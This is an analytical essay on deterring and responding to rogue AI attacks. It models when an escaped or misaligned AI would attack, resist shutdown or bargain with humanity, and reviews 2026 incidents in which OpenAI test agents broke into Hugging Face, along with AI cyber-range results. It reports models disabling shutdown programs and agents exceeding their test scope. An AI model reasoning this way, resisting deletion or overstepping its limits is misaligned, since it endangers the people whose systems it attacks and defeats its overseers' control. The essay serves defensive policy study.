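Suppose a rogue AI is considering an attack that the low-impact defenders can't stop. It gains G if the attack succeeds, loses L if people defeat it with a reserved option, and gets S if it doesn't attack. Let c be the chance that people are willing to use the option, t the chance that they act in time if they are willing, and r the chance that the option works if they use it in time. Multiplying the three gives the chance that the option defeats the attack. On average, attacking is worth

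(1 − c × t × r) × G − c × t × r × L.

The AI holds back if S is higher than this, which means that

c × t × r > (G − S) / (G + L).

The threat has to exceed the fraction on the right. The condition has the same form as the earlier one, q × C > p × B + A, with A equal to −S. Here, though, the same chance appears on both sides, because a reserved option both stops the attack and causes the loss.

The model is only illustrative, because nobody has measured these quantities for an AI system and the numbers below are invented. All six quantities are the attacker's own estimates, so a threat that people fully intend to carry out won't deter the AI if it estimates that c is near zero.

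| Case | c | t | r | c × t × r | Threshold | Does the AI hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G = 100, L = 100, S = 20 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.40 | No |
| The same, but people always act in time | 0.6 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.40 | Barely |
| People always act in time, but S = −50 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.75 | No |

In the first case, attacking is worth 58 on average and waiting is worth 20, so the AI attacks. If people always act in time, attacking is worth only 16 and the AI waits. In the last case, the AI expects its developer to replace it. It now loses 50 by waiting, so the threat that was just enough to deter the AI before is far too weak.

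The product can't be larger than the smallest of the three chances. If the AI thinks people have only a 30% chance of acting in time, greater resolve or better engineering can't raise the product to 0.4. If S is −100, doing nothing is as bad as defeat, so the threshold is 1 and the AI attacks unless it is certain to lose.

How the reserved options are engineered determines r, and how fast the attacker and the officials act determines t. The remaining factors are people's willingness, c, and the attacker's own stakes.

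### Would people give the order?

Schelling (1980) observes in *The Strategy of Conflict* that carrying out a strategic threat typically hurts both sides. People make such a threat to prevent an attack, and if the attack comes anyway, they may prefer to spare themselves the harm. To be believed, they have to show that they would have no choice but to carry out the threat, or arrange to suffer some penalty for backing down.

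If a threat to cut the scheduling supplier's connections fails to deter an attacker, officials still have a reason to carry out the threat until the attacker has finished, because cutting the connections can stop the attack. The nuclear threats that Schelling wrote about lacked this advantage, since destroying Soviet cities would not have given West Berlin its freedom back.

Suppose the cut costs 40 million dollars and has a 70% chance of working. Officials who compare costs and benefits will order it only if the attack would otherwise do more than 57 million in further damage (40 ÷ 0.7). If the chance of success were 35%, the threshold would be 114 million. An attacker that is hard to remove therefore discourages officials as well as the public, and lowers c as well as r.

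The doubt grows when the people who would pay aren't the people under attack. If the hospitals belong to an ally, and officials value each dollar of the ally's losses at 50 cents, the 57 million doubles to 114 million even though the option works as well as before. An attacker might target the ally's hospitals for that reason.

A drastic threat may be less credible than a mild one, and in the model this can outweigh its greater power. The following example assumes that people can always act in time. Suspending one supplier might have a c of 0.9 but an r of only 0.4, which gives 0.36. Shutting down much of the internet might have an r of 0.9, but if the attacker puts c at 0.2, the product is 0.18. An option between the two, with the main example's values of 0.6 and 0.7, gives 0.42 and is the only one of the three above the threshold of 0.4.

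Officials and analysts have rehearsed this sort of decision. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that RAND ran from the spring of 2025. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. They first faced a cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out and were spreading around the world.

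In all four exercises, participants wanted to shut down infected machines and cut critical infrastructure off from attack. They doubted the government could do this, and they wanted to know more about the social and economic harm that doing so would cause. When they were unsure whether more attacks were coming, they leaned towards more aggressive responses. An attacker that hides its intentions may therefore make people more willing to act against it.

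This is modest evidence that c isn't close to zero. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and none of the participants had to explain a real blackout to voters. The exercises also began after the attack, so they show how people might respond to an AI but not whether the AI would have expected that response.

### Leaving something to chance

Officials who fear committing themselves may prefer to say only that they *may* respond. Schelling warns that this admits they have kept the option of doing nothing. If they then let an attack pass, they confirm what the attacker suspected. His warning counts against the vague threshold discussed earlier, at least when the vagueness is about whether officials would want to act.

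Schelling's alternative is "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which the threatener does not fully control the final decision. During a Cold War crisis, both sides put their forces on alert, and a false alarm or a panicking officer could have started a war that neither government wanted. Soviet leaders could be sure that no American president would choose such a war and still be afraid of causing one. A peaceful end to one crisis did not prove that fear wrong or make the next crisis safer.

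Schelling compares this to two people in a rowing boat. If one says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both," the other won't believe it. But if the first starts rocking the boat, the other may well pick up the oars. Similarly, a government can threaten a risk of all-out war even if it would never accept the certainty of one. If it creates a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war and the enemy advances anyway, it still has a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding that war.

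He reinterprets the tripwire in Europe along these lines, as a series of wires rather than one that is certain to set off a war. Each wire is attached to a chance mechanism, so the daily risk of war rises as the enemy advances. He pictures the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the chasm, on which nobody knows exactly where they will slip.

By analogy, the national authority could not convincingly threaten to shut down the internet to save forty hospitals. But a large attack might lead banks, telephone companies and foreign governments to cut their own connections, and their separate decisions could add up to a shutdown that nobody had ordered. Participants in two of the RAND exercises discussed how the public would respond, including whether people might act on their own. A rogue AI couldn't rule out such a shutdown just by predicting what officials would do.

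However, a small risk deters only an attacker with an enormous amount to lose. Suppose the Soviet leaders would have lost 10,000 in a nuclear war, on a scale where G is 100 and S is 20. The threshold is then 80 ÷ 10,100, or about 0.8%, so a 5% risk is more than enough. The rogue AI in the example loses only 100, so it would take a 40% risk to deter it. A risk of 5% a week would add up to just over 40% in ten weeks (1 − 0.95¹⁰), but an attack that takes a few hours would be over before the risk had time to grow.

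The attacker also has to share the risk. An AI with copies on private networks might survive an accidental shutdown better than hospitals would. In that case, officials would be risking mostly other people's safety rather than the attacker's.

People may also need to compel an AI, which is harder than deterring it. Schelling distinguishes between threats that keep opponents from starting something and threats that make them do something or stop doing it. A driver can deter another by parking across the road, because the other must then decide whether to crash. To force a parked car out of the way, a driver has to somehow become committed to hitting it. Once a rogue AI has escaped, people want it to stop and probably to let them delete it. If they are also threatening deletion, the AI faces deletion whether it obeys or not.

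The threat therefore probably works best on an AI that is still deciding whether to escape. At that point the AI may have no copies elsewhere, and obeying could just mean continuing its work.

### What does a rogue AI have to lose?

For L to be large, the AI has to care about something that people can take away, and the obvious candidate is its survival. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) sets out the usual argument that most goals give an AI a reason to stay on, because it can't achieve them once it has shut down. Some models have disabled the program that was about to stop them in order to finish a task, which fits this argument.

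If an AI values survival only as a means to its goal, how much it loses from deletion depends on that goal. An AI that wants a theorem proved loses little if another copy, or a human mathematician, will finish the proof. An AI that wants to control the power grid may lose any chance of achieving its goal, because nobody else is likely to take control on its behalf.

The paper also describes how an AI could come to value staying on for its own sake. Suppose people want the AI to shut down, so each step towards shutting down is useful. If the AI mistakes these useful steps for the reward itself, it gets a little reward for each one, and so has an incentive to stay on and keep taking them. Such an AI would lose something from deletion even if other copies carried on, so people would have more to threaten it with.

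*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a misaligned AI's choice between confronting people and accepting the risk that they will shut it down. In the model, the AI's best strategy for almost all the goals it might have is to prevent the shutdown, unless countermeasures make confrontation worse for it than accepting the risk. The paper's Δ, the AI's incentive to confront, corresponds here to the value of attacking minus the value of waiting. This difference is 38 in the first case in the table. It drops to −4 when people always act in time, then rises to 66 when the AI also expects its developer to replace it.

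These conclusions follow from the model's assumptions, and the paper only conjectures that they hold in more realistic settings. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that neither the informal nor the formal version of the shutdown problem can support fears of an existential catastrophe without substantial further assumptions and evidence.

If the sceptical view is right, fewer AI systems will attack people to avoid deletion. But an AI that doesn't mind deletion could still attack for another reason, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have done. Such an AI would be harder to deter because its L is zero, which raises the threshold in the first case from 0.4 to 0.8.

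Copies reduce the loss further. An AI with 10,000 copies may lose very little when people delete 9,999 of them, if the last one can start again. Suppose a hidden backup would let the AI recover half of what it lost, so L is 50. The threshold is then 80 ÷ 150, or 0.53. The backup raises the threshold, and it also lowers r because it makes the reserved option less likely to work.

Deterrence also depends on whether the copies share a goal. If they do, a copy on a stolen server has a reason not to provoke officials into deleting the thousands of copies that still work for paying customers. If each copy cares only about itself, the threat of those deletions gives it no reason to hold back. No experiment cited here settles which case is more realistic.

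### Bargaining between AI and humanity

So far, people have only threatened the AI. Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, asks in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* when the two sides could make a deal instead. He adapts a standard model of war between states. He assumes AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and are about as powerful as humanity. He thinks the model would not apply to a much stronger AI, just as it does not apply to people stepping on anthills.

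In this model, war is a costly lottery. Let p be the AI's chance of winning and d the share of all resources that the war would destroy. The AI can expect p(1 − d) from fighting, and people can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). If p is 0.5 and d is 0.2, each side expects 40% of the resources. Peace destroys nothing, so both sides would do better with any split that gives the AI between 40% and 60%. In general, the AI's share has to be between p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). (The paper prints the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is what people expect from fighting, not the most they could afford to give away.)

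If people leave this AI with only 10%, it does better by going to war. A stronger threat or a bigger share might stop it. In the deterrence model, a bigger share raises S. If S rises from 20 to 60, the threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.2, so the original 0.21 is just enough to deter the AI, even if people are no braver or faster than before.

Goldstein's paper is mostly about why such bargains would fail. One reason is that the two sides may disagree about who would win. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake. If the AI puts its chances of winning at 80%, it expects to get 64% from war (0.8 × 0.8). People who think the chances are even will offer it at most 60%, which it would reject. Goldstein expects such disagreements because tests of AI ability don't translate into odds of victory, there has never been such a war, and the two sides may analyse the same evidence differently.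 Each side also has an incentive to bluff.

The same disagreement could ruin a threat, for example if officials believe that c × t × r is 0.5 while the AI estimates it at 0.2. Goldstein worries that people will be overconfident, because many don't believe AI systems could ever be real opponents. An AI could be overconfident too, but it might also have good grounds for its low estimate. If it learned from published documents, it may have read that participants in RAND's exercises doubted whether a shutdown was feasible.

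Another reason is that the AI's power may be growing. Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of winning a war today and will have a 90% chance next year. Whoever wins today keeps the winnings in both years, and a war destroys a fifth of the resources. If people fight now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 each year, or 1.44 in total. If they make peace, they can get at most everything this year, and next year the AI will demand at least 0.72, which leaves them 0.28. Their total from peace is at most 1.28, so they attack now. An AI that expects this attack has a reason to attack first.

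In most disputes, the sides can divide what they are fighting over without changing who would win the next fight. An off-switch is different, because an AI that accepts one becomes weaker, and so do people who give one up. Goldstein thinks compromises over such things are unusually difficult. The same problem affects the whole human reserve, because people can't promise to stop threatening a rogue AI without giving up the means to defeat it.

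Deterrence also requires people to assure a rogue AI that it will be safe if it holds back, which they can't easily do. If the AI revealed itself and offered to cooperate, people would be tempted to delete it before it grew stronger. The AI can expect this, so S stays low whatever people promise.

Goldstein suggests giving AI systems property and contract rights so they can trade with people, since trade gives both sides something to lose. He also suggests limiting how quickly AI systems improve, which would reduce the shift in power. Trade could help with an AI that has a legal place in the economy. It is harder to offer to a rogue AI, because paying it not to attack would encourage others to threaten an attack, and the money might help it grow.

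A war that does start may be hard to limit. Goldstein uses a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. If both choose limited war, each gets a payoff of 0.4, and if both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, holding back makes sense only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

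States have found it easier to trust each other's restraint when there was an obvious place to stop, such as a border, a coastline or the first use of nuclear weapons. An AI may have no territory, and no civilians for people to spare in return for their own. Its data centres may also be inside human cities. One possible remedy, adapted from the physicist Leo Szilard, is to publish a list that matches each human city to a cluster of computers that people would destroy if the AI destroyed that city.

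Officials would use a milder reserved option, such as suspending one supplier, to leave room for both sides to stop. But an AI that reads the suspension as the first step towards its destruction will fight as if stopping could not save it. To prevent this misreading, officials would need to have made clear beforehand where they would stop, and to have stopped there in earlier incidents.

Goldstein's argument is conceptual and includes no data on how AI systems bargain. He also assumes that both sides act rationally. His model applies better to an AI that plans far ahead than to systems like the Hugging Face agents, which may never have reasoned about a bargain.

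### States and terrorist groups

The same condition gives very different results for human attackers. The figures here are again invented, and the chance that people defeat the attack stays at 0.21.

| Attacker | G | L | S | Threshold | Does 0.21 deter it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign state | 100 | 400 | 50 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Terrorist group | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0.83 | No |
| Rogue AI that can afford to wait | 100 | 100 | 20 | 0.40 | No |
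| Rogue AI that expects replacement | 100 | 100 | −50 | 0.75 | No |

A state has cities, trade and a government to lose, and it can usually live with the way things are. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on this when they compare their scheme of threatened sabotage to nuclear mutual assured destruction. For the threat to work, the state also has to expect officials to find out who attacked them. If officials won't act until they know, and the state thinks there is a 40% chance they will find out, the 0.21 drops to about 0.08 and the threat no longer deters it.

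A terrorist group may have little to lose and nothing to gain from waiting. If it also wants the outage that the response would cause, the response is a reward. Suppose the group values the outage at 30, so L is −30. The threshold is then 100 ÷ 70, or about 1.4, which no threat can reach.

Officials may have to respond before they know which of these attackers is responsible. Participants in RAND's exercises wanted a different response to each. They would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war and moved to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. Against terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China, and against a rogue AI, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. As Smith and colleagues point out, these plans are incompatible. A threat aimed at one attacker may therefore be useless or even harmful if another is responsible.

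### Where deterrence might survive powerful AI

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (November 2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet consider how AI could undermine deterrence more broadly. They work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. They conclude that deterrence would survive in some scenarios and fail in others, and they describe four ways it could fail.

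The first is that an enemy uses AI to find a way of blocking the response. They think a country that keeps developing many different ways of striking back could probably always do unacceptable damage to an aggressor, though this might start an arms race. In the model, this means keeping r high by having several options that don't all fail for the same reason. The national authority could do the same by preparing both a network cut and a way to shut down individual data centres.

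Deterrence could also fail if nobody can tell who attacked. Satellites can detect a missile launch, and scientists can trace nuclear material, but a sophisticated cyberattack or a slow-acting biological weapon may leave no such evidence. AI could also spread false information about who was responsible.

They also worry about escalation, because AI could help turn a minor crisis into a war and it isn't clear what states would treat as intolerable. For example, a government might regard an attack on its AI data centres as an attack on its army, or only as serious vandalism. They recommend that governments agree on rules about this, but admit that such rules are imperfect.

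They are most pessimistic about a powerful rogue AI. Deterrence needs an adversary that can recognise a threat, weigh the costs and change its behaviour. They think an uncontrolled AI is unlikely to share the incentives that make deterrence work. They also think sanctions, legal liability and even force may have no effect once it can copy itself and secure its own computing power.

Judging by Goldstein's model, this claim by Generous and colleagues seems too general. An AI that plans towards a goal has to weigh what it could lose, or it wouldn't be very dangerous. Their argument is more persuasive for an AI that has already escaped and has copies that people can't reach, because it has little left to lose. But they don't distinguish that AI from one that is still deciding whether to try to escape.

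They warn that developers train AI systems on public discussions of how to detect and counter them, which they compare to giving an adversary one's war plans. But a threat can deter an attacker only if the attacker knows about it. A sensible compromise would be to publish that officials have tested a response and will use it, but keep the technical details secret.

The paper is expert judgement informed by dozens of conversations with national security leaders. It cites examples of what AI has achieved, but it doesn't test whether any threat deters anyone. Its authors also say they haven't found a satisfactory answer to small groups that use AI to build powerful weapons. The measures they discuss for that problem, such as medical countermeasures and safeguards on AI models, are all forms of denial.

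### Resilience as a deterrent

A threat can also be more convincing when carrying it out would do less harm to the people making it. Gruetzemacher argues that resilience, preparation that limits the harm from an AI or from the response to it, would itself deter a hostile AI. He has two kinds in mind, which affect different parts of the model.

One kind makes it harder for an AI to take control. For example, robots could need regular authorisation from computers that people control, with the check built into the hardware. The AI would then have to rely on less certain methods, such as persuading people, and would find a takeover harder to plan. This raises r and may reduce G.

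The other kind protects people from their own emergency measures. If a country has reserves of food and medicine and backup power for its hospitals, its leaders can order a shutdown with less fear of killing their own citizens, which raises c. In the earlier calculation, officials would order a cut that cost $40 million only if the damage it was meant to prevent exceeded $57 million. If a second scheduling supplier for hospitals reduced the cost of the cut to $10 million, that threshold would fall to about $14 million.

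Suppose resilience raises both c and r to 0.9 while t stays at 0.5. The product is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.405, which just passes the original threshold of 0.4, even though people are no faster than before. For an AI that expects to be replaced, though, the threshold is 0.75, and the product would be only 0.73 even if all three chances were 0.9. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that AI systems that know people will soon replace them may take significant risks.

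He makes his claim about deterrence in only a few paragraphs of a conceptual framework and offers no test of it. The more basic claim, that leaders act more readily when acting has fewer downsides, is plausible for people, however an AI might interpret it. Participants in the RAND exercises also wanted stronger infrastructure and backup systems, but mainly so that the country could survive an attack.

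In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the American AI industry more resilient so that rival states have less reason to start a conflict over AI. They were inspired by the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Their argument depends on how governments behave, so it gives little reason to think that resilience would deter a rogue AI.

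Resilience could make some AI systems more dangerous. If shutdowns cause little disruption, people will probably order them more often, including against AI systems that have done nothing wrong. An AI that expects this gains less by waiting. If S fell from 20 to 0, the threshold would rise from 0.4 to 0.5, and the improved threat of 0.405 would no longer be enough. To avoid this, officials would have to be as predictable about leaving an AI alone as about shutting one down.

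## Can an attacker win before people respond?

An authority that is willing and able to cut off a region can still give the order too late. In the deterrence model, t is the chance that willing people act in time. It depends on how long they take to respond and how long the attacker needs to finish.

### Six delays

Decision latency has six parts. Someone has to detect the attack, work out who is behind it, and convene the people who hold escalation authority. Those people have to decide. Others then have to execute the order, and the response may need more time to take full effect. People respond in time only if

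detection + attribution + convening + deciding + executing + taking effect < T + D,

where T is how long the attacker would need if nobody resisted, and D is the delay that the low-impact defenders impose. Both sides of the condition count from the start of the attack.

Suppose an intruder has entered the forty hospitals through their scheduling supplier and wants to wipe all their records and backups. Unopposed, it would need 10 hours, and the AI defenders delay it by 4 hours. These figures are invented.

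| Stage | What happens | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Defenders at several hospitals report the same intruder, and analysts trace its route to the supplier | 3 |
| Attribution | Analysts work out who controls the intruder | 4 |
| Convening | Duty staff wake the officials and connect them securely | 2 |
| Deciding | Officials weigh the harm of a nationwide cut | 3 |
| Executing | The supplier and network companies receive the order and act on it | 2 |
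| Taking effect | The last connections close | 1 |
| **Total** | | **15** |

The intruder finishes after 14 hours, so the officials are an hour late. They could have skipped attribution, because cutting the supplier's connections stops the intruder whoever controls it. They would then have acted within 11 hours, with 3 to spare. They would have needed attribution if the planned response was to seize a gang's money or disable a foreign government's servers.

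Real delays vary from one night to the next. If the total delay is equally likely to be anything from 9 to 21 hours, the average is still 15, but people act within 14 hours in 5 cases out of 12, so t is about 0.42. Each extra hour the defenders delay the intruder raises t by about 0.08, and each hour the intruder saves lowers it by the same amount. If a new model halved T to 5 hours, the intruder would finish after 9 hours and people would never be in time.

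Attackers can also do most of their work before anyone notices. Suppose the intruder spends a month quietly gaining access to every backup and then wipes them all in an hour. T is now more than 700 hours, but if nobody detects the intruder until the wiping starts, detection takes up all but the last hour. The officials need another 12 hours for the remaining stages, and they have only that hour plus whatever delay the defenders can add.

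### What a late response can still do

A response that comes after the attacker has finished can't deny the attacker anything. Cutting off the supplier doesn't bring back deleted records.

Many attacks don't succeed all at once, though. If the intruder starts in the fourth hour and wipes four hospitals an hour, a cut that takes effect in the eleventh hour still saves the last twelve. So even after officials have missed the best moment to act, they should ask how much they can still save. A late cut doesn't help much against theft, because an intruder needs to copy a file only once, or against an AI that needs to get only one copy of itself out.

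People can still punish an attacker months after the attack ends, for example by seizing a gang's servers and money. The delay prevents punishment only if the attacker uses the time to disable the reserve or move out of its reach. Disabling the reserve would be a separate and much harder project for a gang, since wiping forty hospitals' computers doesn't weaken the police. A foreign state would have to cripple another country's government and armed forces to disable its reserve.

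For a rogue AI that wants control, taking control and escaping punishment may be the same project. It hasn't taken control as long as people can still switch it off. Once it has, nobody can punish it, so people can punish it only while they can still stop it.

### A reserve that survives the first blow

Nuclear states faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when a surprise attack on a few known airfields could have destroyed most of a country's bombers. They hid missile submarines at sea, put other missiles in underground silos and kept some bombers ready to take off at short notice. They also built protected command posts and several separate ways of sending orders.

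A government with such forces can wait to find out whether a warning is false, because it doesn't have to respond within minutes. An enemy also gains much less by striking quickly. This would suit the hospitals' officials well, who are slow and will probably never be as fast as software.

The comparison has limits. A submarine can retaliate for an attack on a city but can't save the city, and a surviving reserve would likewise come too late to save the hospitals' records. Submarines are also separate from the enemy they threaten. An order to cut a region's network goes through telephones, computers and private companies that the attacker may already have compromised, so the attack itself could disable the response.

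A surviving reserve against an AI attacker would need at least five things:

- people with escalation authority, and named successors in case nobody can reach them;
- a source of information about the attack that doesn't depend on the networks under attack;
- a way to send orders that the attacker can't block or forge;
- staff who can carry out the orders by hand, using switches that software can't override;
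- clean backups, so that people can afford to leave the compromised systems off.

If each of these has a 90% chance of surviving an attack, the chance that all five survive is 59% (0.9⁵). If the authority has two of each and needs only one, then for each pair the chance that at least one survives is 99%, and the chance that the whole reserve still works is 95% (0.99⁵). This assumes that the failures are unrelated, but two telephone networks that run the same software could both fail because of the same flaw.

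Some of these precautions would also slow people down. A technician who drives to a data centre with a paper order doesn't need the internet, but may take hours to get there. A reserve built this way is better suited to punishing an attacker or stopping a long attack than to stopping one that ends within hours.

### Rehearsing a response to an unknown attacker

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, about uncontrolled AI agents, is the closest thing to a rehearsal of the whole chain. The simulated attack hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and participants learned what was behind it only after a week of scenario time.

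The four groups were quite different. Smith and colleagues report that only one of the third group's 12 members was a current or former official, while all 11 members of the fourth were. The officials included former deputy secretaries and staff from the defence, foreign, treasury and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies. The other participants were analysts from RAND and other research organisations.

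The exercise can't show how long attribution takes. The organisers wrote the week before attribution into the scenario so that participants would have to decide without knowing the culprit, and nobody traced an attack. The exercise also can't show how long people take to convene, because the participants had arranged to meet and a facilitator was waiting for them.

It does show why officials might want to wait for attribution. Participants' plans for China and for a rogue AI were incompatible, so acting on a quick guess could be worse than waiting. Officials who mobilised against China by mistake would have to calm it down before they could ask for its help against the AI. Participants also worried that other states might exploit the crisis, and wanted ways to deter them.

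Participants called some responses no-regret options because they made sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Isolating a data centre would be a reserved option for the hospitals' authority, so even some drastic responses need not wait until people know who was responsible.

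Participants had doubts about a large shutdown, partly for practical reasons. They didn't know which machines were most at risk or which infrastructure to disconnect first. Many of the robots might be imports, so the government would have to work with foreign manufacturers. Some participants wanted physical shutdown switches built into each machine, in case the attacker had taken over its software.

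One group pointed out that by the second half of the scenario the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telephone and internet equipment, leaving officials without a reliable way to coordinate. Many participants thought that responding effectively might be almost impossible. But this pessimism partly reflects the organisers' decision about how far the AI had already spread. The doubts about who could shut down what are better evidence, since they concern the country as it was in 2025.

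### Nine days in July

Real times are available for several stages of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI published many of them to the minute, in Coordinated Universal Time.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain internal information from a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents have copied private source code |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
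| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert about its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI staff begin to stop the agents' test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down a further version of the main model involved |

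Hugging Face didn't need to know who was attacking it to defend itself. OpenAI's statement of 21 July (2026) credits Hugging Face's security team and AI agents with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems before the two companies shared what they knew. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the attack ended two days after it was detected. The response was still too slow to keep the attacking agents from copying four private collections of code.

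Identifying the attacker took much longer, about nine days from the first intrusion. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, unaware that its own agents were responsible. The companies made the connection only when OpenAI, during its own investigation, found stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so, which is how OpenAI realised that both were investigating the same incident, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, a post by the software developer Willison (2026).

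The agents weren't pretending to be anyone else, and OpenAI had good reason to cooperate once it knew. An AI attacker that wanted to hide could make attribution harder. Investigators often identify hackers by habits such as the tools they prefer, and an AI could copy those of a foreign intelligence service. If officials then punished that country, they would be helping the attacker.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to act. On 27 June, a monitoring tool noticed suspicious activity and staff traced it to a cybersecurity test, but the staff on call advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary. On 5 July, others found that agents had taken over an internal system and took it offline. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents reached the public internet the following day. OpenAI admits that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. The first detection came two weeks before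 the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI did not decide to end the tests.

Even after the alert on 19 July, OpenAI took 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the test runs. It was a Sunday, and staff couldn't at first tell from the alert how serious the problem was. In the meantime, agents obtained a large store of credentials, including some for OpenAI's monitoring tool. One set of agents completed its assigned task at 17:34, three minutes before staff began to intervene. The agents apparently didn't try to interfere with the monitoring, but a hostile AI with the same access might have, so a reserve needs more than one source of information.

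A government or other outside authority would probably have needed longer than OpenAI, which owned the computers, employed the people who understood the agents and could stop them without asking anyone. A better-prepared company might have been much faster. The account of the response comes mainly from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour independently, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The alert and the response came later.

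Another case that year took longer to reach the government concerned. An intruder entered a Medicare portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI knew about it in August and reported it to Australia on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened. For most of that time, even Australian officials with full legal power to respond could have had no reason to use it.

### Governments under attack that autumn

In later attacks, governments closed their own systems fairly quickly but identified attackers slowly, if at all. Canada's foreign ministry learned on 25 November that someone had breached a website for export permits. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) reports that officials took the site offline, restored it on 28 November and told the public two days later. By then, the government had been detecting unauthorised activity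 in its networks for several weeks. It believed the attackers were using AI tools, which it said give organisations less time to respond, but it didn't say who the attackers were.

The European Commission first detected an AI-assisted attack on 22 October, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026). It shut down several applications and had restored most of them by 19 November. LB.ua's *Politico* (2026), a Ukrainian article relaying Politico's reporting, says the Commission urgently convened its highest internal crisis body in early November, and that the commissioner for technology briefed her colleagues on 18 November. The crisis meeting therefore came at least ten days after the first detection, and the briefing nearly four weeks after it.

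The Commission wasn't necessarily undefended for those ten days, because technicians can take an application offline without waiting for a crisis meeting. The hospitals' AI defenders are in a similar position. The delay would matter more if the only effective response needed an order from senior people. Even after the Commission confirmed the attack, TechRadar's *European Commission says it was hacked by attackers using AI tools* reported that nobody had confirmed who was behind it.

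The attackers had used ARTEX, a publicly available AI tool. Human Events' *EU hit by cyber attack after FBI warning*, an article on a political news site, reports, quoting an FBI advisory, that some intrusions with ARTEX went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. At that point, the hospitals' officials in the example above would still have been waiting for a name. But these were only some of the intrusions, probably including the fastest, and an attacker with privileged access may still need many hours to do serious damage.

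### How fast are AI attackers in tests?

In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported results from testing the AI model Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a cyber range, or simulated computer network. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take human experts about 20 hours. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. The network was weakly defended, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

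AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. The designers didn't plant a route for the attacker to find. They expected no model released in 2026 to get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced that two had got through.

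| Model | Successful attacks | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and the numbers of runs come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The newer model was almost three times as fast as the older one. If its times were the same in attacks on the hospitals, officials who needed 15 hours would be too late in nearly half of them.

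The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. This may matter more than the median, because an attacker can run many copies of a model against the same target. If the copies don't interfere with each other, the attack takes only as long as the fastest copy. Each run costs a few hundred dollars, so even a small gang could afford a dozen runs.

However, Zero Energy had automated security software on its computers, but no security team and no AI system that could respond to an intrusion. For the timing condition, the test therefore provides some evidence about T for one small network and almost none about D. A defender that isolated machines and revoked passwords might have delayed the attack by an hour or a week, or stopped it altogether. AISI says that a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" anyone who was monitoring the network.

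A configuration error also made the test easier than AISI intended. It let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without any passwords, so the times leave out some of the work of getting in. The researchers had also switched off one of Windows' protections, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and removed the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. The simulated company's network was small, had no real users and, unlike most companies' networks, didn't rely on cloud services.

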